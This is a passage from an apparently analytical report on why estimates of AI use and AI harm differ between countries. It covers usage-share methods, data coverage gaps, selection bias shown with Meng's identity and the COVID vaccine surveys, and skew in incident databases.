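For example, suppose 30% of a country's Microsoft users use AI and its device factor is 0.5. The desktop estimate is then 15%. With a mobile ratio of 1.2, the mobile estimate is 18%. If using AI on a phone were unrelated to using it on a computer, 15% × 18%, or 2.7%, of people would do both, and the total would be 15 + 18 − 2.7 = 30.3%. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 18%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume, so they expect their final figure to be slightly too high.

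The method also assumes that AI use splits between phones and computers in the same way as other web use. The researchers concede that this is hard to check. Errors are likely to be largest in countries where most people go online by phone, because the desktop data covers less of their use.

### Countries where few users share their data

Windows users can refuse to send Microsoft diagnostic data. In parts of Europe, the vast majority do. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers replace part of its figure with the global average:

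**weight = local opt-in rate / global opt-in rate**

**blended value = weight × local value + (1 − weight) × global average**

Suppose the global opt-in rate is 60% and the local rate is 15%, so the local figure gets a weight of 15/60, or 0.25. If 40% of the local users who share data use AI, and the global average for AI use is 15%, the blended value is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 15% = 21.25%. The adjustment almost halves the country's figure before the researchers apply the device and mobile factors.

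A similar rule would be dangerous for monitoring harm. If the country's harm rate were four times the global average, the blended rate would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1, or 1.75 times the average. The local rate would have to reach five times the average before the blended rate reached twice the average. A country with a quarter of the average rate would have a blended rate of 0.81 times the average. Countries with poor data would nearly always look close to average, so an analyst might overlook the places that most needed investigation.

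Blending a country's estimate with the global average makes sense when the estimate comes from very few people, as with the shrinkage that drug-safety researchers use. But a low opt-in rate can still produce a large sample. In a country with ten million Windows users, a 15% opt-in rate would supply data on 1.5 million people, so chance variation would be tiny. The main problem is that those 1.5 million may differ from the other 8.5 million. Blending reduces that error only if the whole country happens to be closer to the global average than the people who share data are.

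Readers could reverse the calculation if they knew the opt-in rates. In the example, they would subtract the global part and divide by the weight: (21.25% − 11.25%) / 0.25 = 40%. But the paper's country table omits them, so readers cannot tell which figures the researchers blended or by how much.

The researchers also group countries with too little traffic or very small populations. Of the 147 economies in the study, only 111 have their own estimates. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has the same figure as Ghana, Mali and Niger (8.71%) because that figure is a regional average. A surge in AI use confined to Nigeria would be diluted in that average.

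Regional averages are especially misleading when combined with a country's own statistics. Misra and colleagues also calculate AI use among people with internet access. They get 55% for Burundi, higher than for France or Norway, by dividing an East African average of 6.37% by Burundi's own level of internet access, which must be about 12%. The result is a poor estimate of how many Burundians with internet access use AI.

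Where a country has its own estimate, dividing by internet users instead of all residents can still be informative. In Pakistan, about 10% of working-age people use AI, compared with 34% in Canada. Among people with internet access, the figures are 33% and 35%. A harm rate per resident would make Pakistan look safer than Canada mainly because a smaller share of Pakistanis is online.

Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's data is limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, so their estimates for these countries may be incomplete. They estimate that China had more than 195 million AI users after the release of DeepSeek, the most of any country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists Iran and Russia among the 15 fastest-growing economies since June 2025, with increases of 31% and 25%. These increases could be real, but they could also result from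 a change in the set of computers that send data.

In that first-quarter edition, 17.8% of working-age people worldwide were using AI. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore, 47.8% in France, 39.5% in Australia, 38.1% in Israel and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. South Korea's share had risen by 43% since June 2025, to 37.1%, so a harm rate calculated from the old number of users would now be far too high.

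### Where the measures disagree

The table compares Anthropic's index for August 2025 with Microsoft's estimates up to June 2025. Dividing Microsoft's figures by its world average of 15.1% puts them on a similar scale to the index.

| Country | Anthropic's AI Usage Index | Microsoft's AI User Share | AI User Share / world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | 33.9% | 2.2 |
| Singapore | 4.57 | 58.6% | 3.9 |
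| South Korea | 3.73 | 25.9% | 1.7 |
| United States | 3.62 | 26.3% | 1.7 |
| United Arab Emirates | below 2.2 | 59.4% | 3.9 |
| France | 1.94 | 40.9% | 2.7 |
| India | 0.27 | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 | 8.7% (regional average) | 0.6 |

Both measures of AI use are generally higher in rich countries, but their top-ranked countries differ. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in Microsoft's data but outside the top 20 in Anthropic's. Israel ranks first in Anthropic's data and 12th in Microsoft's.

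Much of the disagreement comes from what each company counts. Microsoft counts a person who asks one chatbot a single question the same as a programmer who uses several all day. Anthropic counts conversations with Claude, so the programmer counts for far more, but only if they use Claude heavily. Israel's high index could reflect a fairly small group of heavy Claude users. In India, the share of people using AI is close to the world average, so the low index suggests that most AI users there prefer other products or use Claude only occasionally. Microsoft's adjustments may explain some of the remaining differences, particularly in countries with low opt-in rates.

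Mixing the measures can produce large errors. Suppose Anthropic published the number of harmful Claude conversations in each country, and an outsider divided it by Microsoft's estimate of AI users. Israel has about 11 times as many Claude conversations per estimated AI user as India: (7.00 / 33.9) / (0.27 / 14.2). Israel would therefore look 11 times as dangerous even if the risk per conversation were identical. To avoid this, Anthropic would need to publish the number of Claude users or conversations alongside the number of harms.

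### Checking the figures from outside

Researchers can use web traffic to check estimates of AI use without relying on AI companies' own records. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* compares countries using website visits estimated by the company Similarweb. The World Bank has used similar data to rank countries by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, and Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users caused these high rankings. Their own figure for Suriname is a regional average, so neither source gives a reliable estimate of how many people there use AI. Counts of website visits also exclude phone app use, and VPNs can make a visit appear to come from another country.

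Misra and colleagues also compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT". Search interest was exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, which they take as support for their finding that demand is strong in developing countries. The search data fit their estimate for Pakistan, but they estimate that only 12% of people with internet access in Sri Lanka use AI, well below the average of about 20%. Either many Sri Lankans look up ChatGPT without using it, or Microsoft's 12% estimate is too low.

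Surveys are a better check because they can cover every product and device, and can ask how many hours people spend using them. The Pew Research Center reported in March 2024 that 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT, which is close to Microsoft's US estimate of about 25% a year later. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Pew asked whether people had ever used one product, while Microsoft estimates current use of 19 products.

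A survey has to sample from the whole population to measure exposure. Anthropic's 2026 survey on AI and work sampled about 9,700 Claude users, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of a country uses Claude. A random sample of 1,000 residents would measure the share using AI to within about three percentage points. That is easily precise enough to detect an error as large as the one in the blending example, where 40% became 21.25%. But Misra and colleagues point out that surveys comparable to Pew's are scarce outside the United States.

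## Whose use is missing from the data, or recorded in the wrong country?

Even an exact count of a product's users leaves out people who use only other products, and it may place some users in the wrong country. A coverage gap is use that never enters the data analysts work with. These gaps skew harm rates if the missing use is more or less harmful than the recorded use. People whose use goes unrecorded often differ from those whose use is recorded, and the gaps are larger in some countries than in others.

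### Countries where a product is not on offer

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, which has more AI users than any other country by Microsoft's estimate. Researchers can learn almost nothing from the two companies' figures about how often Chinese users become dependent on a chatbot or get dangerous replies about suicide, because those harms occur on Chinese products.

The OECD tried to measure chatbot use across companies by counting unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. It found that these sites account for essentially all web traffic to chatbots in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that does not include China. It reasoned that people who use other chatbot sites almost always use one of these three too. This method works for counting people but not for finding where harm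 occurs, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month and talks to a companion chatbot every night counts only as a ChatGPT visitor.

Some people in blocked countries get access anyway, such as the user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign. Others may turn to free public services. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of stories people wrote with chatbots, suggests that one such service's users may include people in countries where ChatGPT is banned. Getting around a block takes effort, so those who manage it probably include a higher proportion of programmers and people with something to hide than the general population. A harm rate calculated from their conversations would be a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users in the same country.

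### VPNs and the Seychelles

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server that may be in another country. A developer that locates users by IP address then records the server's country instead of the user's.

This may explain an odd result for the Seychelles in Anthropic's data for November 2025. Anthropic reported that income differences explain much of the variation in Claude use between countries. A country with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% more use relative to its working-age population. The blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) reanalyses the figures in three income groups, and in the middle group the Seychelles had a usage index many times higher than any other country's. The post suggests VPN or proxy traffic as a plausible cause, but this is a guess.

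Among the 37 middle-income countries other than the Seychelles, income explained only about 17% of the variation in use. The estimated slope was 0.44, which means that a country twice as rich would have 36% more use. Anthropic's analysis of all countries found a slope of 0.71, which corresponds to 64% more use.

Removing the Seychelles explains only part of that difference. The 0.71 comes from all countries, and a relationship often looks weaker within a narrow range of incomes. Google also found, in data on its own AI products, that adoption rises with national wealth, so the overall pattern probably holds. But an analyst who studied only middle-income countries and didn't check for outliers could draw the wrong conclusion because of one country of little more than 100,000 people.

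Traffic recorded in the wrong country distorts the figures for small countries most. Suppose 500,000 people use a chatbot in a large country and 5,000 use it on an island. If 1% of the large country's users connect through a VPN server on the island, the large country's recorded total falls by 1%, while the island's total doubles.

The effect on harm figures can be even greater. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 islanders use the chatbot for fraud, compared with 200 in every 100,000 of the VPN users. The island's 10,000 apparent users would then include one islander and ten VPN users committing fraud, or 110 per 100,000, more than five times the island's true rate. Requiring a minimum number of conversations does not prevent this error, because the VPN traffic can lift a small country above the minimum.

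Use can also be recorded in the wrong part of a country. Anthropic found high Claude use per person in Virginia and linked it to the state's large share of technology workers. Virginia also has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, so some of its recorded use could come from people elsewhere connecting through VPN servers there. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributes.

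### Resellers and billing addresses

Resellers buy access to a model and sell it on, often to people who cannot open an account themselves. Tamkin and colleagues found resellers on Claude. If a reseller in Singapore served 10,000 people in China through one account, the developer might record a single, very active user in Singapore. Prevalence by user would then miss almost all of these people, while prevalence by conversation would include their use but assign it to Singapore.

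Locating users by billing address avoids the VPN problem but creates others. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, from OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one service. They used billing addresses because they considered IP-based location imprecise or anonymised. They acknowledge that some customers pay through third parties and that a large firm's account may combine activity from several regions. Staff in Nairobi could therefore appear as users in Germany if a German parent company paid the bill.

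A developer that has both an IP address and a billing address for an account can check whether they are in the same country. If they differ for 2% of accounts in one country and 40% in another, analysts should trust the second country's figures much less. But many free accounts have no billing address, so this check works mainly for paying users.

### Business customers and API traffic

Many published studies cover only personal accounts. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, introduced what was then the largest study of consumer use. That study covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, as *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examines 249,834 Claude conversations, all from consumer plans.

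Businesses often use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly to the model. Anthropic publishes some data on its own API, but the country figures it released in January 2026 covered only Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The June 2026 edition of its data covered chat, API traffic and Cowork, a tool that users can give longer tasks. Customers can also reach Claude through other companies' cloud services, which are not part of Anthropic's API.

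*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* cites Anthropic figures showing that 74% of API use related to work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai. Computing and mathematical tasks made up nearly half of API traffic but about a third of Claude.ai conversations. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of API traffic. A study of consumer use alone would therefore miss much of the harm from mistakes in automated office work, such as an AI system wrongly rejecting insurance claims.

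API traffic also includes apps that other companies build for consumers, such as companion chatbots, tutors and customer service systems. For example, a teenager in Brazil might talk to a companion app made by a US company. The app's server sends the request, so the model developer may see only a US business customer and never learn where the teenager lives. Harm in countries that mostly use foreign apps could then be counted in the countries where the app companies are based. API access also suits large-scale fraud, since a program can request thousands of personalised messages automatically.

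Some companies have started to include this traffic in their studies. Google's first ATLAS report used 15 million conversations from products including the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search and the Gemini API, according to *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026). The data covered more than 150 countries and 140 languages. ATLAS is a study of economic activity, but its scope suggests that a company could also monitor harms across consumer and API products.

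### Conversations that developers do not keep

OpenAI and Anthropic offer some business customers zero data retention, which means they do not store prompts and replies after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms have clear reasons to ask for it, so the missing records probably hide errors in medical, financial and legal work more than other harms. The gap may be widest where privacy law is strict, as in the European Union. A developer could run a classifier on each conversation before deleting it and keep only the label, but nobody could later check the label against the text.

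OpenRouter's data has a similar limit. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of prompts or replies, only to records such as the model used, the time and the number of tokens. For subject matter, they relied on OpenRouter's own labels, which cover about 0.25% of prompts and replies, all from customers who agree to share data in return for a discount. Fraudsters and companies with confidential data may prefer to pay full price, which would leave their use unlabeled.

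The labels would also make some harms hard to find. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it would miss a dangerous request further down. Aubakirova and colleagues combine adult content with role-playing games in a single "Roleplay" category, which alone can't show how much of the use is sexual.

Developers may also delete relevant conversations before sharing data with researchers. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which made up fewer than 5% of the total but could number as many as 13,000. Because the study concerns how people work with AI, this hardly affects most of its questions. In a study of misuse, however, the same step would remove many of the cases the researchers wanted to count.

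### Rival products

A developer's usage data covers only its own products. If Anthropic found little emotional dependence among its users in a country, the problem could still be common there on companion apps designed to encourage it. This gap in coverage is largest where local products are popular, and for harms that occur mainly on specialised products, such as apps that generate sexual deepfakes.

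When someone talks to several companies' chatbots about suicide, each company sees only some of the conversations and may see too little to recognise the danger.

Adding the companies' figures together does not solve this problem. Suppose one company reports 1,000 users in crisis and another reports 800. If 500 people appear in both figures, the true total is 1,300, not 1,800. Outsiders cannot calculate the overlap from aggregate data.

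### Downloadable models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, in which case its developer receives no usage data. OpenRouter offers a partial view of how popular these models are.

| Type of model | Average share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, November 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Proprietary, from outside China | 70% |
| Open-weight, from outside China | 13.7% |
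| Open-weight, from China | 13.0% |

The Chinese models' share of use rose from as low as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models from all countries handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may be more willing than most people to try open-weight models. But the data leave out models that people run on their own hardware. Open-weight models' share of the whole market could therefore be higher or lower than a third. The figures are also a year old.

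More recent evidence suggests that Chinese models have become common in American business. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on startups and large companies that use these models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs object mainly on security grounds, but this use also affects monitoring. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, any record of harmful replies stays with that company. US figures can therefore have large gaps even though the leading American developers study their own users closely.

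The most serious deliberate misuse probably happens on downloadable, open-weight models, where usage data doesn't capture it. People can remove these models' safeguards, and the developer has no account to ban, so someone who wants to produce child sexual abuse material or malware has good reason to choose one. The gap exists in every country, but it distorts comparisons most where open-weight models are popular, because a shift towards them would appear in the data from monitored products as a fall in misuse.

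### What a filter for work removes

Companies also leave out some of the conversations they record. For its first Economic Index in February 2025, Anthropic took about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work, its societal impacts leader Deep Ganguli said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). That was a sensible choice for research on jobs, but the later figure for work use was 46%, and at that share the filter would discard more than half of all conversations on Claude.ai.

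The discarded conversations probably include much of the sexual role-play, harassment and emotional distress. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that usage reports by two leading companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content.

A filter that keeps only work conversations can also hide differences between countries. Suppose sexual content appears in 1% of work conversations and 5% of other conversations everywhere. In a country where 30% of conversations are about work, the overall share is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%. In a country where 70% are about work, it is 2.2%. After filtering, the share is 1% in both. The mix of uses does vary between countries. Anthropic found that the rate of personal use is highest in rich countries and the rate of coursework is highest in the poorest.

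Researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched the AI Observatory in August 2026. It offers an independent view of this wider use by combining seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. The datasets contain 24,521 conversations and 85,633 exchanges between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025, according to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that companies' usage reports have "no independent source to corroborate" them. The Observatory covers several companies' products, so researchers can also compare how people use different models.

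The sample is too small to measure rare harms by country. A harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would appear about 25 times in the whole sample. If the conversations came evenly from 150 countries, most countries would have no cases. Users also average about five conversations each, so a few heavy users could noticeably change the results.

People may also be less willing to share conversations about crime, sex or suicide, so datasets that depend on consent may contain too few of them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* also uses public collections of conversations, but it does not treat any of them as a random sample or use them to estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics.

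Combining datasets does not make the combined data representative. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the Observatory's categories to English conversations from three public collections. Adult or illicit content appeared in 10.4% of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 4.6% from WildChat and 1.8% from ShareGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, while ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to share and that were later filtered for inappropriate material.

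A pooled figure depends on how much each dataset contributes. A mix of 90% LMSYS-Chat-1M and 10% ShareGPT would contain 9.5% adult or illicit content, but reversing the proportions would lower this to 2.7%. A researcher couldn't tell from either figure how common such content is among AI users as a whole.

### Why more records do not solve the problem

It may seem that a developer with millions of records should get close to the truth despite these gaps. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why this is often wrong in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). The error in an average calculated from incomplete data is:

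**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here f is the share of the population recorded in the data, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person, and ρ is the correlation between being recorded and having the outcome. If people with the harm are more likely than others to be recorded, ρ is positive and the data overstate the harm; if they are less likely, ρ is negative and the data understate it. The formula is an identity, so it gives the exact error for any set of records.

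The formula depends on the share recorded, rather than the number of records by itself, and on how the people in the data differ from those outside it.

Suppose a country has 100 million AI users and a developer has records for 25 million, so f is 25%. If ρ is only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × √3 × σ, or about 0.017σ. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting the two equal gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

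**equivalent random sample = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.25 / (0.75 × 0.0001) ≈ 3,300**

The developer's 25 million records give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 3,300 people. The table shows how this equivalent sample size changes with coverage if ρ stays at 0.01.

| Share of the 100 million users recorded | Records | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | about 100 |
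| 25% | 25 million | about 3,300 |
| 50% | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 90% | 90 million | 90,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 can have a large effect on the estimate for a rare harm. Suppose 0.15% of all AI users in the country show signs of suicidal planning. The standard deviation is then √(0.0015 × 0.9985), or 0.0387, and the error is 0.067 percentage points. The developer would report 0.217% instead of 0.15%, even with a perfect detector. This would happen if its records covered about 36% of the users who show these signs but only 25% of everyone else.

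With a correlation of −0.01, the records would cover about 14% of the people in crisis, and the developer would report a prevalence of 0.083%. If the correlation were positive in one country and negative in another, prevalence would appear 2.6 times as high in the first country as in the second, even though the true figures were the same.

The usual margin of error would not show how far off the estimate is. With 25 million records, the 95% margin for sampling error is only about 0.0015 percentage points, while the actual error is 0.067 points, more than 40 times as large. Collecting more records from the same kinds of users would narrow the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

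Sampling at random from the developer's own records does not help either, because random selection removes bias only when everyone in the population of interest could be chosen. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* uses a random sample, but only of consumer conversations on Claude.ai. If the developer in the example analysed a random million of its 25 million users, its estimate would on average have the same error of 0.067 points.

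A developer cannot calculate ρ from its own data, because it does not know how common the harm is among people it has not recorded. It needs a reliable figure from elsewhere.

### What happened with the US vaccine surveys

Researchers had such a figure for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

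| Survey | Approximate size | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 responses a week | 17 percentage points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 responses every two weeks | 14 percentage points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 responses per survey | Close to the CDC count |

Delphi-Facebook, the largest survey, had the largest error. It recruited people through Facebook, and only a small share of those invited took part. Axios-Ipsos used a panel that Ipsos had recruited from randomly selected home addresses, and it gave internet access to people who had none. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a Delphi-Facebook estimate from 250,000 people could be no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of 10.

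Meng's identity shows that slight selection was enough to cause this error. The United States had about 255 million adults, so 250,000 responses covered about 0.1% of them, which makes √((1 − f) / f) about 32. Adults were fairly evenly split between vaccinated and unvaccinated, so the standard deviation was about 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore implies a correlation of 0.17 / (32 × 0.5), or about 0.01, the same as in the chatbot example.

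The organisers had weighted the responses to make them more representative, but large errors remained. Delphi-Facebook did not adjust for education or for race and ethnicity. Household Pulse adjusted for both, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Even among people with similar characteristics, those who were vaccinated were apparently more likely to respond.

AI developers could have the same problem if, for example, people in distress prefer companion apps to general chatbots. Developers usually have no equivalent of the CDC count that would reveal it. For common harms, a well-designed survey could fill that gap. If 5% of a country's residents had lost money to a scam they believed involved AI, a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would estimate that share to within about 1.4 percentage points, whichever product the scammer had used. The same survey would find only one or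 two cases of a harm that affects 0.15% of people.

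## Why do reports of AI harm differ from country to country?

Outsiders who want to compare countries have few surveys and little usage data, so they rely mainly on reports: news stories collected in public databases, notices that companies must send to regulators, and complaints from users. The reporting rate, which is the share of harms that reach one of these channels, can differ between two countries even if AI is equally dangerous in both.

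### How a harm drops out before anyone counts it

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through to appear in a public incident database. Suppose a woman buys a cream for joint pain because a well-known doctor recommends it in a video. The doctor never made the video, and the cream does nothing. The table follows 10,000 such cases in each of two hypothetical countries.

| Stage | What has to happen | Cases left in country A | Cases left in country B |
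|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The buyer realises that someone cheated her | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI produced the video | 4,200 | 2,500 |
| Recording | A bank or police force keeps a record that mentions AI | 3,360 | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | Someone tells a journalist, who publishes the story | 1,680 | 375 |
| Capture | A database contributor or a program finds the article | 1,008 | 75 |
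| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident | 907 | 68 |

Country A has 13 times as many recorded cases as country B, although the share of cases that pass any one stage is at most three times as high there. The largest difference is at the capture stage, where a contributor who reads only English would miss most articles in country B.

The type of harm also affects whether it gets reported. A US chatbot that produces a shocking reply has a good chance of entering a database, because the reply can go viral and the company may issue a statement. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

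Slow harms are also easy to miss. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 cases against 79 for addiction or compulsive use. They warn against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem, because dependency develops in private and rarely produces a single event that someone could report.

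### Which countries the databases cover

Most of the evidence on AI harm comes from three databases. Volunteers and editors add news articles to the AI Incident Database, and members of the public can submit cases to AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles the third using software that finds incidents in the news.

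| Database | Size | Known geographic skew |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 | Africa: about 4.2% of incidents, February 2020 to July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | 905 entries in May 2024 | United States 46.9%, United Kingdom 6.5%, China 5.9%, India 2.3%, Canada 2.0% |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in December 2026 | Africa: about 1.3% of incidents, February 2020 to July 2026 |

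The African figures come from *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but a smaller share of reported incidents. Lower AI use explains part of that gap, but it cannot explain why Africa's share is three times as high in one database as in the other over the same period. The editors of the AI Incident Database search African news outlets and fact-checking services, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Most of the African cases they find are deepfakes, scams and other harms that are fairly easy to spot.

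*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports 424 AIAAIC entries for the United States and 21 for India. Anthropic's figures for August 2025 show only three times as much Claude use in the United States as in India. The comparison is rough, because AIAAIC also covers systems such as self-driving cars, and its country field can refer to where a system comes from rather than where it caused harm. Even so, greater exposure to AI is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference on its own.

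The AI Incident Database's coverage of a country can depend on which languages a few people read, because a few people submitted most of its incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters, counting all anonymous contributors as one, had supplied more than 70% of the incidents by May 2024. The most common sources were British and American, led by the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined a later copy with 962 incidents and found that the most active submitters were mostly current or former editors.

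Companies add little to this record. In 2023, the editors began tagging public responses from the companies involved, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that outsiders cannot analyse incidents that developers record only internally.

The OECD monitor depends less on individual contributors. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The monitor can still find only what "reputable international news outlets" publish. Its method also changed in November 2024, so before comparing years, analysts need to check that older entries have been reclassified.

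The software adds articles to an event for four days and probably treats later articles as a new event, so a case that stays in the news through a lawsuit and trial may produce several entries. This inflates the figures for countries where the press and the courts pursue such cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

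Some entries involve no harm. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. A count of all entries by country would therefore measure public debate as well as harm.

Studies that pool the databases rely mostly on the OECD's sources. The OECD supplied 7,027 of the 9,705 entries in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) and 1,143 of the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded. Breaking the entries down by company does not remove the bias either because, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

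### What drug safety teaches about under-reporting

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades but still learn of only a small minority. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

The amount of reporting also varies widely between countries. In *Global Patterns of Adverse Drug Reactions Over a Decade*, Aagaard, Strandell and colleagues (2012) found that some high-income countries sent the World Health Organization as many as 613 reports per million people a year, while no low-income country sent more than 21. Much of the gap probably reflects how easily patients and doctors can report a problem, though people in rich countries also take more medicine.

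Laws require drug manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive, but they cannot report side effects that nobody mentioned to them. AI companies can look for unreported harm in their own records, but laws that require them to report known incidents do not necessarily require them to search.

### How media reports compared with mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues used California's mandatory collision reports, which companies must file within ten days, to check the AI Incident Database's record of driverless-car incidents. They say the two sources overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months.

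The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Late news coverage did not explain the weak correlation. The highest correlation, found by shifting the media data by two months, was only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

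#### Correcting for late reports

Recent months always look too quiet because some incidents have not yet reached the news. Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between each incident and its reports, discarded impossible or very long delays, and fitted a curve to the rest. They then scaled up the counts for recent months, which amounts to:

**corrected count = recorded count / share of reports expected to have arrived by now**

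Their curve for driverless cars implies that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days and 82% within 180 days. If a database held three incidents, all 30 days old, the corrected count would be 3 / 0.59, or about five.

A correction for reporting delays cannot recover incidents that never reach the news, and it leaves a month with no recorded incidents at zero. It would also make comparisons between countries misleading if reports from one country usually arrived later than those from another. An analyst would need a separate delay curve for each country, but many countries have too few recorded incidents to fit one.

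#### Sorting harms into phases

Health agencies often describe an epidemic by its phase when they lack an exact count. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI harms, each of which could call for a different response, from watching for early signs to audits and mandatory reporting. They assign each month a phase based on how many standard deviations its level is above or below the series' average, and on its trend over three months.

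| Phase | Meaning | Rule for driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, though some may have happened | Count of zero |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic early incidents | Level below −0.3, trend above 0.05 |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents growing faster than use | Trend above 0.05 at any level |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A persistently high rate | Level of 0.3 or more, trend of 0.05 or less |
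| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards limit them | Level from −0.3 to 0.3, trend of 0.05 or less |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, because safeguards work | Level below −0.3, trend of 0.05 or less |

They applied these rules separately to the media data and the state data. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Like Fleiss's kappa, Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement:

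**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

The two sources were bound to disagree in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, so the rules put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The state recorded at least one collision in every month, so its records were never in that phase. The two sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

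The rules also leave a lot to judgement. A low but rising count fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". Raising the upper threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would move 26 months, a fifth of the full series, from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated". Counts alone are not enough to establish that safeguards caused a low rate, since journalists may have lost interest.

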